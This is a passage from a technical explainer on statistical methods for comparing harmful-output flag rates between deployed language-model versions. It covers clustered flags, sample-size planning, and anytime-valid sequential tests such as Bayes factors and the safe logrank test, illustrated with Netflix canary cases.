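| Every flag treated as independent | 72 | 108 | 1.50 | 1.11–2.02 |
| Same flags, variance multiplied by five | 72 | 108 | 1.50 | 0.77–2.92 |
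| First flag from each user | 48 | 52 | 1.08 | 0.73–1.60 |

The first analysis would lead the developer to conclude, wrongly, that B was more harmful. The other two would not.

#### Grouping by user

The analyst has to estimate how much clustering there is, usually with a *robust variance*, also called a sandwich variance. The ordinary variance treats each flag's contribution to Gill's running score as independent, while the robust variance adds up each user's contributions before squaring the totals. With p = 1/2, each flag from B adds 0.5 to the score, so a user with nine of them contributes 4.5² = 20.25 to the variance, compared with 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 if the flags were independent. Using the robust variance changes the interval but not the estimated ratio, which is still the ratio of flags per turn over all traffic.

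This works well when many users draw flags. It is unreliable if three people produce most of the flags, because the variance estimate then depends mostly on three totals. Grouping flags by user may also be wrong. If an attacker has many accounts and moves them all to whichever version is easier to exploit, the resulting flags form one large cluster, so the analyst should group them by attack.

#### Shared random effects

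Another approach is to model the differences between users. Each user i gets an unobserved multiplier η_i, which statisticians call a *frailty*, and the intensity becomes

λ_i(t) = η_i · λ₀(t) · exp(β z_i).

The multipliers average 1, and their variance, θ, measures how unequal users are. The frailty model estimates how the rate would change if the same user moved from A to B. If B multiplies everyone's rate by the same factor, the frailty model and the robust method estimate the same ratio. The ratios can differ if B is worse only for persistent attackers. The frailty model also requires the analyst to assume a shape for the distribution of η, but the robust method does not.

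#### Counting only first flags

Keeping only each user's first flag removes bursts. If flags are rare, the resulting ratio estimates how much more likely a user is to encounter any harmful output on B. It discards information about severity, so it would miss a difference between versions if harmful conversations began equally often on both but lasted three times as long on one. A developer could report this ratio beside the ratio for all flags, since a large gap between the two suggests that a few users account for much of the difference.

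### Planning for clustered flags

With a variance five times as large, the developer needs five times as many flags. The even split then requires about 330 and the 1% canary about 8,250, or 82 million turns. Zhang and Hattori review a formula that predicts this inflation factor when each person has a constant event rate λ over a trial of length τ:

inflation factor = 1 + τ × Var(λ) / E(λ).

Here E(λ) is the average rate and Var(λ) is its variance between users. If one user in 400 produced all the flags, at an average of four each, the factor would be about 5.

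The factor grows with the length of the trial. Keeping the same users for twice as long would double the number of flags but raise the factor from 5 to 9, so the developer would gain only about 11% more information. Doubling the number of users would double the information. When a few persistent people produce most of the flags, a developer should add users to the canary instead of running it longer.

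Nobody has a good estimate of Var(λ) before a release, and Zhang and Hattori warn that a wrong guess can leave a trial underpowered. They propose monitoring the robust variance during the trial, using data pooled from both groups, and running the test once the variance is small enough. In their simulations, this procedure achieved the intended power without seriously increasing false alarms. Detecting a doubling with 80% power requires the standard error of log R to fall to 0.693/2.80 = 0.25.

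### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A safety team won't want to wait for the planned number of flags if the new version is obviously dangerous. But an ordinary test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the team runs it once. Each additional look is another chance for random variation to produce a false alarm. With ten equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If the team keeps looking indefinitely, it will eventually find a "significant" difference even between identical versions.

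Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that engineers at Netflix repeatedly applied one-time tests to canary releases to catch faults early. Lindon et al. simulated the consequences by comparing two data streams from the same distribution and testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per stream. In 100 simulations, two common tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while a test designed for continuous monitoring raised none. The inflation was much smaller in a simulation by Lindon and Malek, where a repeated chi-squared test raised 654 false alarms in 10,000 runs and their own sequential test raised 37.

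*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should use sequential alarms to monitor deployed language models, including for abrupt shifts in safety and refusal behavior. Such alarms need a statistic that stays valid no matter how often someone checks it.

### Lindon and Malek's sequential test

Lindon and Malek start from the probability that the next event comes from each version, as the partial likelihood does. If the versions are equally harmful, the next flag comes from B with probability s.

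The test compares this prediction with that of a rival model in which the probability can take any value. The rival model begins with a prior distribution over the possible values and updates it after each flag. The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the observed flags under the rival model divided by their probability if the versions are equal. With x of n flags from B and a uniform prior, it is

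BF = x! (n − x)! / [(n + 1)! × sˣ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ˣ].

The stopping rule is to declare a difference as soon as BF reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The developer can check after every flag, stop early or continue past any planned end, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

This is because, if the versions are equal, the Bayes factor behaves like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. Suppose traffic is evenly split and, under the rival model, the next flag comes from B with probability q. A flag from B then multiplies the Bayes factor by q/0.5, and a flag from A multiplies it by (1 − q)/0.5. If the versions are equal, each happens half the time, so the average multiplier is q + (1 − q) = 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets will on average end with no more than $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one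 in 20, because otherwise the gambler could profit on average by stopping there.

With an even split and a uniform prior, the team can stop if the first eight flags all come from B, because the Bayes factor is then 2⁸/9, or about 28. After 100 flags, the test needs 66 from B, which gives a Bayes factor of 21.6. An ordinary test that the team ran only once would need 61, because it doesn't have to allow for repeated checks.

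The prior matters more in a small canary. A uniform prior gives the first flag a 50% chance of coming from B, so if B serves 1% of turns, a first flag from A cuts the Bayes factor to about 0.5. If the developer expects small differences, Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating the prior around the values that equal rates imply. A poor prior delays detection but does not cause extra false alarms.

#### Intervals that remain valid at every look

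The same calculation provides a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true ratio. At any point, the interval consists of the ratios the test has not rejected. After 100 flags, 66 of them from B, it runs from about 1.0 to 3.9, while the ordinary interval runs from 1.3 to 2.9.

A developer needs such intervals to approve a release as well as to block one. If two versions are identical, a test that stops only when it finds a difference will run forever at least 95% of the time. Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule, which ends the test once the interval excludes any difference large enough to matter. For model versions, the developer might stop when the upper limit for R falls below 1.25, provided it chose that threshold in advance.

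### Software faults and rare harms

Lindon and Malek describe a streaming service that was testing a new version of its software on some users. The engineers counted successful play starts, which the software reports whenever a video begins after the user presses play. A bug affected about 60% of devices. The test detected the drop in play starts in less than a second, and the engineers aborted the release.

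Lindon and colleagues report two more cases at Netflix, using a related test that compares entire distributions. The test took about 65 seconds to detect a small increase in how long videos took to start, and about 11 seconds to detect a drop in play starts. They estimate that the existing tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, describe a rewrite of an Android app that was meant to speed up playback but caused crashes. Their test detected the resulting rise in customer support calls almost immediately. A large streaming company now uses the method on all its active A/B tests.

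Harmful outputs take much longer to compare because the tests learn from events, and flags are rare events. Lindon and Malek prove that when the versions differ, the logarithm of the Bayes factor eventually grows by a constant average amount per event. With p as the true probability that an event comes from B, that amount is

p log(p/s) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − s)].

If the flag rate doubles, the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows by an average of 0.057 per flag with an even split and 0.0038 with a 1% canary. It has to reach log 20, or 3.0. This takes at least 53 flags on average with an even split and about 800 with the canary, even if the test is designed for exactly the right ratio.

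The streaming bug needed a similar number of events. If traffic was evenly split and every affected device failed to play, about 32 play starts would have been enough. A large streaming service can collect that many almost instantly. A chatbot that serves a million turns per hour at 10 flags per 100,000 would take about eight hours to collect 800 flags. If clustering multiplied the requirement by five, it would take 40 hours. Both times exclude the grader's processing time.

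Long tests also need to allow for changes in traffic. The test that Lindon and colleagues used at Netflix assumes that the times between events follow a stable distribution. They consider this assumption reasonable for a test that lasts seconds, but note that changing usage patterns will probably violate it when events arrive slowly. They suggest comparing the proportions of events from each version instead, as Lindon and Malek's test does, because changes in total traffic then cancel out.

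Lindon and Kallus also provide simultaneous bounds on the expected number of events from each version and on the difference between them. The developer can use these to estimate how many additional harmful outputs the new version has produced, which can't be determined from a ratio alone. Their test of equality assumes that equally harmful versions would have the same event rate in both groups, so it suits an even traffic split better than a 1% canary.

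### The anytime-valid logrank test

The *logrank test* is a standard way to compare how soon events happen in two groups. It checks whether the score from the Cox partial likelihood, evaluated at R = 1, is further from zero than chance would explain. *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) develops a version that allows continuous monitoring. This version divides the partial likelihood at a chosen ratio, R₁, by the partial likelihood at R = 1 and stops when the result reaches 20.

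For model versions, each flag from B multiplies the evidence by R₁/(sR₁ + 1 − s), and each flag from A multiplies it by 1/(sR₁ + 1 − s). If R₁ is 2 and traffic is evenly split, these factors are 4/3 and 2/3. If B is a canary with 1% of traffic, they are 1.98 and 0.99, so a flag from B nearly doubles the evidence and a flag from A reduces it by 1%. As in the ordinary partial likelihood, B's share s can change during the release.

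Because model versions stay in the risk set after a flag, the logrank test and Lindon and Malek's test use the same probabilities for the next flag. But the logrank test compares equal rates with one chosen ratio, R₁, while Lindon and Malek's averages over many ratios. If B is twice as harmful and flags arrive in exactly the expected proportions, the logrank test with R₁ = 2 stops after about 54 flags, and Lindon and Malek's test with a uniform prior stops after about 90.

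The faster test can miss a real difference if the developer chooses R₁ badly. If B's true rate is only 1.2 times A's and R₁ is set to 2, the evidence tends to shrink with each flag, and the test will probably never stop. ter Schure and colleagues recommend setting R₁ to the smallest ratio that would matter in practice. They also offer versions that estimate the ratio from earlier events and keep the guarantee against false alarms.

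#### Comparison with planned interim looks

Clinical trials usually handle early looks at the data with *alpha spending*, which divides the permitted false-alarm probability among the looks and requires setting a maximum number of events in advance. ter Schure and colleagues compare the methods for a hazard ratio of 0.7, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% error rate. A single test at the end needs 195 events. With ten planned looks, the maximum is 205 events for the O'Brien-Fleming method, which requires very strong evidence to stop early, and 245 for the Pocock method, which applies the same threshold at every look.

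The anytime-valid test has no maximum number of events, so a team that must plan for 80% power needs to allow for more of them, though the test can often stop early. In simulations, it needed about as many events on average as the single test or noticeably fewer, except at extreme ratios where the single test was itself unreliable. It always needed more events on average than O'Brien-Fleming, but it lets the developer extend an inconclusive comparison without losing the guarantee, or multiply the evidence from separate releases in different countries.

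The exact test is also useful for canaries because it keeps its guarantee when the groups are very unequal in size. Alpha-spending methods rely on approximations that work poorly in that case. Ter Schure and colleagues found that a normal approximation to their own test also lost its guarantee when one group was two or three times as large as the other, and a 1% canary is far more unequal than that.

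### Continuous monitoring with clustered flags

None of these guarantees holds if one user's flags all land on the same version and the test counts them as independent. In the earlier example, eight consecutive flags from one persistent user on B would be enough to stop Lindon and Malek's test. The simplest remedy is to count only each user's first flag. Then, if the router assigned users at random and the version makes no difference, each newly flagged user is on B with probability equal to B's share of users, whatever happened before.

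Zampieri (2025) develops this idea for clinical trials in *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values*. After seeing a patient's outcome, the analyst bets on which treatment the patient received. The test relies only on random assignment for its validity, so it needs no assumption about how outcomes are distributed. Zampieri describes the method as conservative and recommends it as a complement to model-based tests.

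A developer that tracks many kinds of harm also has to raise the threshold. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. If each were tested independently with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be as high as 64%. Requiring a Bayes factor of 400 instead of 20 in each category brings the overall chance back to 5% or less. With an even split, the fastest possible test for a doubling in one category would then need about 106 flags in that category instead of 53, because log 400 is twice log 20.
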